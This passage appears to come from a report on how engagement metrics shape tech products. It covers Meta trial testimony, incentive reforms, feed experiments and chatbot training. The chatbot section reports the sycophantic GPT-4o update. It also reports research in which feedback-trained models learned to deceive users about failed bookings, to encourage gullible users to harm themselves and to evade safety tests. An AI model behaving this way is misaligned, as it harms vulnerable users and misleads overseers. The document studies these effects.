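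In *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Zuckerberg said he had at some point decided against giving teams "specific goals around time". He assumed that "if something is valuable, people will do it more", and thought that having people use an app more than they wanted to was bad for Meta in the long run. In Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, he added that people who do not feel safe in an online community eventually leave for another.

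His argument is plausible for an app that bores or annoys people. It is less convincing for one they find hard to put down, because a user can regret an evening of scrolling and still return the next day. He acknowledges that people sometimes use an app more than they want to, which means that, for a while, how much they use it may not reflect how much they value it.

Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that he did not give teams the goal of increasing time spent. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed for double-digit increases. Zuckerberg responded to the suggestion that he had misled Congress by saying, "I strongly disagree with that" (Cyprus Mail, 2026). One of the emails included a goal of 12% more time spent for 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations*, which cites *The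 Wall Street Journal*.

The states' exhibits in Oakland included a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. *Meta faces tough test as Calif. social media addiction trial reaches midpoint* (Dinzeo, 2026) quotes an employee's email about the plan for 2017, which begins "Mark has decided that the top priority for the company in 2017 is teens". The attached slides listed time spent as a "top line goal" and included a goal to increase it among children under 13. Meta's lawyers suggested that the references to children under 13 concerned separate products for them, which the company has since abandoned.

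None of this contradicts Zuckerberg's account of the later years. Lee (2026) reports in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* that, in a deposition jurors in New Mexico watched in March, Zuckerberg conceded that Meta had treated time spent as "one of the major engagement goals" but said it had begun focusing on other metrics sometime in 2017. There is also some evidence that he meant it. In early 2018 he told investors that Facebook had begun to show fewer viral videos, which cut the time people spent there by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%.

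The documents from 2022 are more awkward for Zuckerberg. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle's *Takeaways* describes a list of "milestones" in which Instagram expected average use to grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that these were forecasts of what good work would bring, not goals. Lanier also produced a document in which Mosseri said his personal "stretch goal" was to put Instagram on course to overtake TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg called time spent a way to compare Instagram with its competitors. Luciano-Adams quotes a 2022 performance review in which Mosseri described his main goal as keeping Instagram culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens".

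A forecast can differ from a goal, and Mosseri's review does not show what was in any engineer's review. But people who work for an executive usually know what the executive is trying to achieve. If the head of Instagram measured success partly by time spent, a team could reasonably expect credit for raising it, whatever its own written goals were.

Dropping time-spent goals would also leave many other engagement metrics in place. In 2021 Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against addictive design, told a Senate hearing that Facebook graded teams on the number of sessions and growth in weekly users, though not on time spent. Senator Chris Coons then asked the company to list the metrics that affected performance and pay. Meta (2023) gave no list, even when Coons asked whether Harris was right. It replied that its process was "holistic", did not depend on any single metric,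 and included goals for safety, security and objectionable content as well as engagement. It added that an organisation would not count as successful if its changes raised both engagement and problematic content.

If Zuckerberg's account is true, it supports Béjar on who decides what gets built. Zuckerberg says he removed time goals because he no longer wanted them, which implies that he could also have added goals for reducing harm.

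Leaders have incentives too. Mosseri testified that he earns about $900,000 a year plus performance bonuses. He also receives stock worth tens of millions of dollars, according to *Instagram boss reveals he's paid $900K per year* (Munis, 2026). An executive paid in stock may set growth goals for the same reason that Ruth builds her feature. This explanation fits Zuckerberg less well, because he owns about 13% of Meta, worth some $215 billion at the time of the trial, and his job doesn't depend on a performance review.

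### Competition as a third explanation

Perhaps neither engineers nor executives have much choice. If a company gives up engagement for safety and its rivals do not, it may lose its users to them without making anyone safer. On this view, changing rewards or leaders makes little difference unless the change applies to the whole industry.

Mosseri described the pressure in a separate trial, the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Meta. Time spent on Instagram had stopped growing in mid-2018, at 36 minutes per person, and Zuckerberg was pressing him to meet Wall Street's expectations. "If you're not growing, you're slowly dying," he said, according to MLex. The company's documents and testimony described TikTok's later rise as an "existential problem".

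A March 2026 BBC article by Marianna Spring and Mike Radford, republished by MyJoyOnline, drew on accounts from more than a dozen insiders. It describes how Meta launched Instagram Reels, its copy of TikTok's short videos, in 2020. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, said the company did so without adequate safeguards. He gave the BBC an internal study, which found that bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than in those on the main Instagram feed. Hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement were 7% more prevalent. Another former senior employee said Meta assigned 700 staff to expand Reels while refusing its safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten people for election integrity.

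A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, worked on reducing "borderline" content, which covers harmful but legal posts such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. He said that a senior vice-president stopped this work as Meta fell behind TikTok, and that management gave the share price as the reason. He said people were looking for 2% or 3% more revenue in the next quarter.

Something similar may have happened at TikTok. Ruofan Ding, who helped build its recommendation system from 2020 to 2024, said his team changed the algorithm almost weekly to win market share, and he began to see more borderline posts. Engineers treated each video as an ID number and relied on other teams to remove the harmful ones. Meta denied that it deliberately amplified harmful content for money, and TikTok called the claims against it fabricated.

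Both companies changed course in the same direction under the same pressure, as the competition argument predicts. But the insiders' accounts also support the other explanations. An executive's decision ended Tim's work. Motyl said that safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to launch a protection, and that those teams had "incentives to not let those products launch" because toxic posts attracted more engagement. Competition may have determined the goal, which then reached engineers through leaders' decisions and rewards.

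The timing and Zuckerberg's freedom to act also weaken the argument. Meta was already trying to increase the time users spent by 12% before TikTok existed outside China, though it had other rivals then, such as Snapchat. Zuckerberg also holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so investors cannot remove him. In 2022, Meta could afford to lose $13.7 billion on its virtual-reality division despite loud complaints from investors, so it could have afforded a dozen more safety staff.

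### Wells Fargo ends its sales goals

Companies in several industries have changed what they reward after a scandal. Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, gave its branch staff demanding targets for selling accounts and cards, and their bonuses and sometimes their jobs depended on meeting them. In September 2016 regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million. Staff had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and submitted about 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised. A review of a longer period later raised the total to as many as 3.5 million accounts.

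The bank had told its staff not to engage in such conduct and had already fired some 5,300 people for it over about five years. The conduct continued, which suggests that punishing individuals achieves little while their replacements face the same pressure. In an investigation published in April 2017, the bank's independent directors blamed a distorted sales culture and performance management system, combined with aggressive managers.

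Wells Fargo ended sales goals for branch staff on 1 October 2016, three months earlier than planned. In January 2017 it introduced a new pay plan based more on customer service, account use and team results. In October 2016 customers opened 44% fewer checking accounts than a year earlier and applied for half as many credit cards.

Changing incentives rarely has such a large, quick effect, but the scandal caused some of it. Account openings in September were already about 25% below the previous year's, while the goals were still in force. The chief executive resigned in October, the bank tightened its checks on new accounts, and many customers presumably avoided it. The fall in openings also does not measure the fall in fraud, since honest sales fell as well.

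The case also doesn't let us separate the effect of rewards from that of leaders' goals. For years, executives had cited the number of products per household to investors as a sign of success, and the branch targets served that strategy. When the bank abolished the targets, it changed both the strategy and the reward.

### Facebook pays for progress on social issues

Early in 2019 Zuckerberg told Facebook's staff that their bonuses would depend partly on the company's progress on "major social issues", including harmful content, election interference and privacy. The other criteria were building useful products, supporting businesses and communicating more openly. The company didn't assign fixed weights to these priorities, so its board's compensation committee had to judge the overall result.

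The change applied to the company's score, a multiplier shared by all employees, and left individual ratings as a separate part of the bonus. It therefore gave any one engineer little incentive. If an engineer there with a target bonus of $30,000 made a safety fix that raised the multiplier by a tenth of a percentage point, she would gain $30. Under Meta's 2026 scale, moving from the second-highest individual grade to the highest is worth $25,500 a year on the same target.

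Facebook did not publish a comparison of what its teams built before and after, but it began to report the prevalence of hate speech, meaning the share of all views that go to posts breaking its hate speech rules. In the third quarter of 2020, prevalence was 10 or 11 views in every 10,000. By the third quarter of 2022 it had fallen to about two, according to Meta's answers to the Senate.

The new bonus may have contributed, but the first of these figures came more than a year after it began, so there is no baseline. Facebook was also improving its automated detection and had hired thousands of moderators. In July 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a federal privacy case, and a year later many large companies stopped advertising on it in protest over hate speech.

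Béjar worked at Instagram for most of this period. He objected to the emphasis on prevalence because it counts only posts that break the rules, and his group had found before 2015 that well over 90% of what users reported broke no rules. His survey figures on sexual advances date from 2021, two years into the new bonus scheme. So Facebook improved a number it had chosen to track while, by his account, neglecting harm it did not track. In Oakland he called Meta "incredible at taking a metric and reducing it", which criticizes its leaders but comes close to praising its engineers.

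### Microsoft and Boeing put safety into pay

Microsoft went further and changed individual reviews. In April 2024 a US government review board examined how hackers linked to China broke into senior officials' email, and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. In May Microsoft said it would tie part of its top executives' pay to security. A third of the individual-performance part of their annual bonuses now depends on it. In August Kathleen Hogan, then its head of human resources, told all employees that they would have to discuss their security contributions in their reviews, and that managers would consider these when recommending rewards.

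Microsoft's first figures, published in September 2024, measured effort. The company reported that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on security, and that it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive customer environments from its cloud. These figures suggest that Microsoft took the work seriously, but they don't count successful attacks, which customers care about and which are rare and depend partly on the attackers. In July 2025 hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations after a first patch had failed to fix the problem. The attack is weak evidence against the reform, because the affected versions ran on customers' own servers and the reform was less than a year old.

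Microsoft had changed much more than pay. It had started its security programme in November 2023, before it altered anyone's pay, and had since appointed security officers across its product groups. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. He also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that year, and he got $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose to $79 million because most of it was stock, which suggests that a security bonus is a small part of pay at that level.

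Boeing changed its bonuses after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. The company had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Until then, financial results had determined 75% of the annual bonus score for managers and other non-union staff, and operational goals, including quality and safety, had determined the rest. In March 2024 Boeing raised the share for safety and quality to 60% in its commercial aircraft division. In its defence and services divisions, financial results still counted for 75%, but safety and quality now made up the entire remaining 25%.

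Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to track six measures of production, including the hours spent on rework and the amount of unfinished work that moves down the assembly line. In September 2025 the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue some of its own airworthiness certificates, and in October it raised the limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 42 aircraft a month. Both decisions suggest the FAA saw improvement.

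However, the bonus was only a small part of what had happened by then. The FAA had imposed the production limit in January 2024 and sent more inspectors into the factories. Boeing had replaced its chief executive and started to refuse defective fuselages from its main supplier, and a strike had stopped most production for seven weeks. The limit may have mattered more than any bonus, because managers have much less reason to rush aircraft out of the factory when the regulator will not let them build more. The bonus plan also left out the unionised machinists who assemble the aircraft.

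### What would tell the explanations apart

If individual rewards decide what gets built, a company that changes its performance reviews but keeps its growth targets should build different products. If leaders' goals decide, that company should keep building much the same products, while a company that keeps its reviews should build different ones as soon as its executives want them. If competition decides, a change to either reviews or goals should not last once a rival starts to gain users.

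The Wells Fargo, Microsoft and Boeing cases don't show whether rewards or priorities mattered more, because leaders changed both together, with regulators watching. The cases are evidence against the strongest form of the competition argument, since all three companies had rivals and still changed course, at least for a time. Facebook's bonus is slightly more informative. Its leaders announced a new priority but barely changed what an individual could earn, and the results appeared mainly where leaders had also chosen a metric. That pattern is consistent with both the incentive view and Béjar's view.

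The reversal on "Take a Break" supports Béjar's view more clearly. The well-being team had wanted the safer default all along and needed no new incentive to propose it. The feature changed when the company's leaders were willing to accept the downside. But this is only one feature, lawsuits may have changed the leaders' minds, and the case shows leaders blocking an idea that came from below. Ruth's case supports the opposite view, since her executives never asked for a clingy chatbot and might not have thought of one. Reviews probably matter most in cases like hers, which involve many small choices that no executive sees.

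On balance, leaders' goals seem to be the more basic cause, and to reach engineers mainly through reviews and promotions. This is built into the multitask model, where the employer sets the bonus rates. Competition helps explain when leaders push hardest, as Meta's did after TikTok's rise, but not why they hold back on safety measures that cost little.

Microsoft may eventually provide a better test than any of these cases. It now considers security in each engineer's individual review, while its executives race to sell AI products. If security still takes priority when it delays a launch that the executives badly want, that would be good evidence that rewards can work against a leader's goals.

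## Whether optimising for engagement harms users

It would hardly matter whether engineers pursued engagement for their bonuses or on executives' orders if doing so didn't harm users. Critics of engagement metrics usually combine three claims: that the metric changes what the company builds, that the changed product harms some users, and that it leaves users worse off on average. The second claim can be true without the third, because a feed could seriously harm a few people while mildly entertaining everyone else, leaving users no worse off on average.

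### How a feed adds up predicted actions

When someone opens Facebook, software has far more posts to choose from than she will ever read. For each post, a model predicts how likely she is to like it, comment on it or share it. The software multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions", which it measured with a point system. Posts with higher scores went nearer the top. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, that a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30.

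Suppose a user's cousin posts a holiday photo, and a page the user follows posts an attack on politicians the user dislikes. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Action | Points | Chance for the photo | Adds | Chance for the attack | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 6% | 0.06 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.15 |
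| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 4% | 1.20 |
| Score | | | 0.75 | | 1.81 |

The attack scores much higher than the photo, although she is more than three times as likely to like the photo. If every action were worth one point, the photo would score 0.26 and the attack 0.21. Facebook also applied multipliers that depended on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers. A multiplier of 2.5 for friends would put the photo ahead again, so the result depends heavily on weights and multipliers that someone at the company has to choose.

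A CNN story carried by KEYT, a Californian television station, describes how Facebook chose the weights. The company analysed experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many additional original posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a comment earned 15 to 30 points depending partly on its length, so a long insult could earn as many points as a long message of condolence.

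Mark Zuckerberg presented the change to Facebook's feed algorithm as a sacrifice that would reduce the time people spent on Facebook, and it did. But Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that it had also slowed a decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. That summer, many users told the company in surveys that their feeds had got worse. Its data scientists warned that misinformation and toxic posts were unusually common among reshares. A Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

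Some of these witnesses had their own reasons to complain. Publishers had lost traffic, and a political party may prefer to blame software for its own attacks. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. However, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents attracted especially many comments and reactions, above all angry ones. Facebook had just made comments and reactions more valuable. The case is good evidence that a metric changes the product, and here it also changed what publishers and politicians posted.

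Facebook later reduced some of the weights. By September 2020 an emoji reaction was worth between zero and two points. In spring 2020 the company also removed a boost for civic and health posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, after tests showed that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team behind the change, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. She reported that he was open to testing this, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the interactions metric.

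### What Twitter's algorithm selected

Social media users may see angry posts because the ranking algorithm promotes them, or simply because they choose to follow angry accounts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) describes an audit of Twitter designed to separate the two explanations. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed in random order.

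Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time, and more hostile about 57% of the time. People also felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, after reading the political tweets the algorithm chose.

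Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Across all topics, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had shown that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform. Zuckerberg's argument that people do more of what they find valuable therefore holds weakly for the feed as a whole, but not for political tweets.

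Asking users what they want may not solve the problem. When the researchers reranked each person's 20 or so tweets by stated preference, the resulting selection was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A larger pool of tweets might give a different result, since the algorithm had selected about half of the tweets in this one.

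The audit gives strong evidence about what the algorithm selected in one month of 2023. Its evidence of harm is weaker, because a reader who feels worse about Republicans straight after reading a tweet may stop feeling that way within hours. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% of them were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey.

### Whether a different feed changes people

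To find out whether such effects last, researchers have to change what people see for days or months. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as support for political violence and hostility to the other party. Posts with at least four features counted as polarising. About one post in ten met that threshold before the experiment changed any feeds.

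Participants used their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, some had polarising posts moved far down their feeds, while others saw more of them. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study. Those who saw fewer polarising posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 4.1. Those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The group that saw fewer polarising posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but there was no significant difference in emotions at the end of the week.

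Piccardi and colleagues compared the change in warmth to about three years of rising partisan dislike in the United States, which makes an uncertain two-degree effect sound large. Nobody knows whether the effect would last or grow. The experiment also tested a type of content, not the engagement metric itself. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but polarising political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement algorithm may therefore promote hostility mainly because it promotes political posts.

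The preprint found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. *Science* published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to ScienceBlog, that version found that people with the cleaner feed spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with what they saw. Even a small loss like this would fail a launch rule that allows no fall in engagement.

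The main contrary evidence comes from the 2020 US election, when Meta let outside academics run experiments with its users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports on a study of about 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The researchers gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation.

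Two other Facebook experiments from that election, one removing reshares and the other showing people less from like-minded sources, also did not detect a change. All three estimated effects on polarisation of less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error about as large. For comparison, dislike between the parties in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or nearly 0.03 a year. The experiments make a large, quick effect unlikely, but they can't rule out one equal to a year of that growth.

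A chronological feed is also a poor stand-in for a healthy one. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press pointed out that it showed users more untrustworthy content, and that political attitudes rarely respond to short-term changes in a product. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, users moved some of their time to TikTok, YouTube and Reddit, which use their own algorithms. Because only the participants' feeds changed, politicians and publishers had no reason to write calmer posts.

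Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found another reason why turning an algorithm off may reveal little of its effect. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. People who moved the other way hardly changed. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after it was turned off.

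If Facebook's algorithm works similarly, the 2020 experiments measured whether three months without it could undo the effects of years with it, not whether it had an effect to begin with. But a shift towards Republican priorities is not a harm in itself, and Gauthier and colleagues found no change in which party people identified with.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent experiments, tested feeds that researchers had designed to be better. It assigned 9,386 people to one of five new rankings or to a control group, on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings promoted posts that showed curiosity or reasoning, and one added news from reliable sources.

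On average, the new feeds reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, just enough to be statistically significant. The 2020 experiments could easily have missed an effect that small, so the two results may not conflict. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A company would have trouble using these figures to prove that it can't afford a less divisive feed.

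However, participants with the improved feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants with phones still had their ordinary feeds there. The experiment therefore does not show what changing the feeds on every device would do, but it also does not support the claim that engagement ranking makes the average adult unhappy.

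The participants in all of these experiments were adults, and most of the experiments were mainly about politics. Parents who sue social media companies complain of lost sleep, self-harm and compulsive use. Meta's own research on teenagers addressed these problems more directly.

### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

Developers train chatbots with a weighted sum similar to the one used to rank a feed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, the developer scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The developer decides how much weight each signal gets.

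For its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An invented example shows how such a signal can reward flattery. A user asks whether he should leave a steady job to sell candles. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs count for a fifth of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. The flattering reply scores higher once the thumbs count for more than a third, and at half it leads by 0.75 to 0.65.

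OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company called this an early assessment, and it does not attribute the sycophancy to user feedback alone.

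Before the launch, some of OpenAI's in-house experts were worried about the model's tone and style, although none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

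A thumbs-up measures approval, which is not quite the same as engagement. But OpenAI's A/B test also tracked how people used the model, and employees said those with the new version were more likely to return daily. User metrics thus affected both the training and the decision to launch. The episode strongly supports the claim that metrics change the product. It is weaker evidence of harm, because OpenAI published no figures on how many people the model hurt, though families have since sued the company over deaths they attribute to ChatGPT.

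OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that soon becomes annoying, but it may not if users stay satisfied with bad advice.

### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown some months earlier that such training can lead a model to manipulate and deceive users. They started with a small model from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made the approved kind of reply more likely and the rejected kind less likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle with the updated model until its approval ratings stopped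 rising.

The experiments used four settings. Simulated therapy clients wanted to return to drugs or violence and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Others were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. A third group asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. In the last setting, users wanted to book a ticket but could not see that the booking tool had failed.

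The chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds of training. It encouraged the therapy clients, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the dangers of what the undecided users were considering. When a booking failed, it learned to claim success or to talk the customer out of the trip, for example by asking whether he really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

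Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy clients sensible. Only the others rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to tell the two kinds of client apart. Even when only 2% were gullible, it encouraged those clients to harm themselves or others and gave the rest normal advice.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's safety test scores, which could make a developer overconfident. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

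The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers designed the vulnerable ones to reward bad behaviour. They admit that the feedback from users who had tried something harmful was unrealistic. A company would normally combine user feedback with other rewards, as OpenAI did, and real people may not reveal their weaknesses so clearly. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't measure how often it does.

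Meta trained its AI characters directly for engagement and relied on separate safety tests before each release. Tests that use typical conversations could miss a model that misbehaves with one user in 50.

### What happens to real chatbot users

The best-known trial with real users produced evidence for both sides. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

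The engaging voice increased use by 42%. People who had it chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that the engaging-voice group was slightly less lonely than the text group and scored about 0.1 lower for emotional dependence on the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5. This is the opposite of what we would expect if engaging design were harmful.

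But if an engaging voice harms people by keeping them online longer, adjusting for time spent will hide that harm. In the same data, people who chatted more each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels.

That finding has its own weakness, because participants chose how long to chat beyond the daily minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might chat more and feel lonelier without either causing the other. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Overall, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

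The trial also involved only light use. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025), reports that participants received $100 for completing the study. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. No participant averaged anywhere near as much use as the nineteen-year-old who talked to Ruth's chatbot for most of the night, so the trial can't establish that people like him are safe.

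The work on sycophancy gives clearer evidence of an average effect, though on a narrower outcome. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) begins by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the user in 51% of the cases where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

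The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans, seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points. On the advice questions, AI affirmed users 87% of the time and humans 39%, so AI did so more than twice as often. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero only because the researchers had selected posts where the verdict went against the poster. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, are now old, so these rates don't describe current chatbots.

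Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated themselves on scales from 1 to 7.

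| Experiment | Belief that they were right, after sycophancy | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, human-like or machine-like style | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the reply's label (AI or human) nor its tone (warm or mechanical) made a significant difference, so the second experiment largely replicated the first. The effect shrank but persisted when people discussed their own lives, about which they presumably had firmer opinions. Age, personality and familiarity with AI did not explain it, so it doesn't seem to be confined to unusually vulnerable people.

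In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants also preferred the chatbot that misled them. They rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality in both the imagined and the live conversations, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Stated willingness is weaker evidence than actual use, but it fits the reports about GPT-4o's A/B test. A team that compared these two chatbots on user ratings and return visits would probably launch the sycophantic one, even though it is worse for users.

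The evidence of harm has limits. Participants said what they intended to do after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. In the live experiment, the researchers couldn't know who had been at fault, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been right. There was also no group that thought the conflict over alone, so part of the gap may come from the frank chatbot talking people into an apology rather than the flattering one talking them out of it.

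### Why an average can miss serious harm

Suppose a product has no effect on most of its users but lowers the well-being of 2% of them by one standard deviation. That is a serious decline, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the bottom sixth. Average well-being falls by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for experiments like those of 2020 to detect reliably. If the product also raises the well-being of the other 98% by about 0.02 standard deviations, the average does not change.

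A null result on average well-being is therefore compatible with thousands of users being badly harmed, or with none. To find out which is true, researchers have to study the users most likely to be in trouble, and outsiders rarely have enough of them. In Ruth's A/B test, the share of users with a session longer than three hours rose from 0.40% to 0.46%. A test needs about 190,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The MIT and OpenAI trial had about 109 people in each of its nine conditions, so at Ruth's rates a typical group would have contained no such users.

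A large company can easily run a test of that size. If Ruth's chatbot has 100 million users, the rise means 60,000 more people with very long sessions. Some of them will be writing novels or fixing code, and the count doesn't distinguish them from people who have stopped seeing their friends. The company could survey a sample of these users before the launch, but outside researchers can't because they don't know who the users are.

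## The case for an internal risk function that can stop a launch

A company can find out before a launch what is happening to its heaviest users, but this helps them only if someone with authority acts on it. Ruth's product director heard about the three-hour sessions and shipped the feature anyway. People who argue for a strong internal risk function would say that the reviewer did her job but the company gave her too little power. They would give her the authority to stop the launch and enough protection to use it.

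Supporters of an internal risk function expect executives and engineers to go on favouring engagement because of their growth targets and bonuses, so they want to give someone else the job of resisting it.

### Why advice alone is weak

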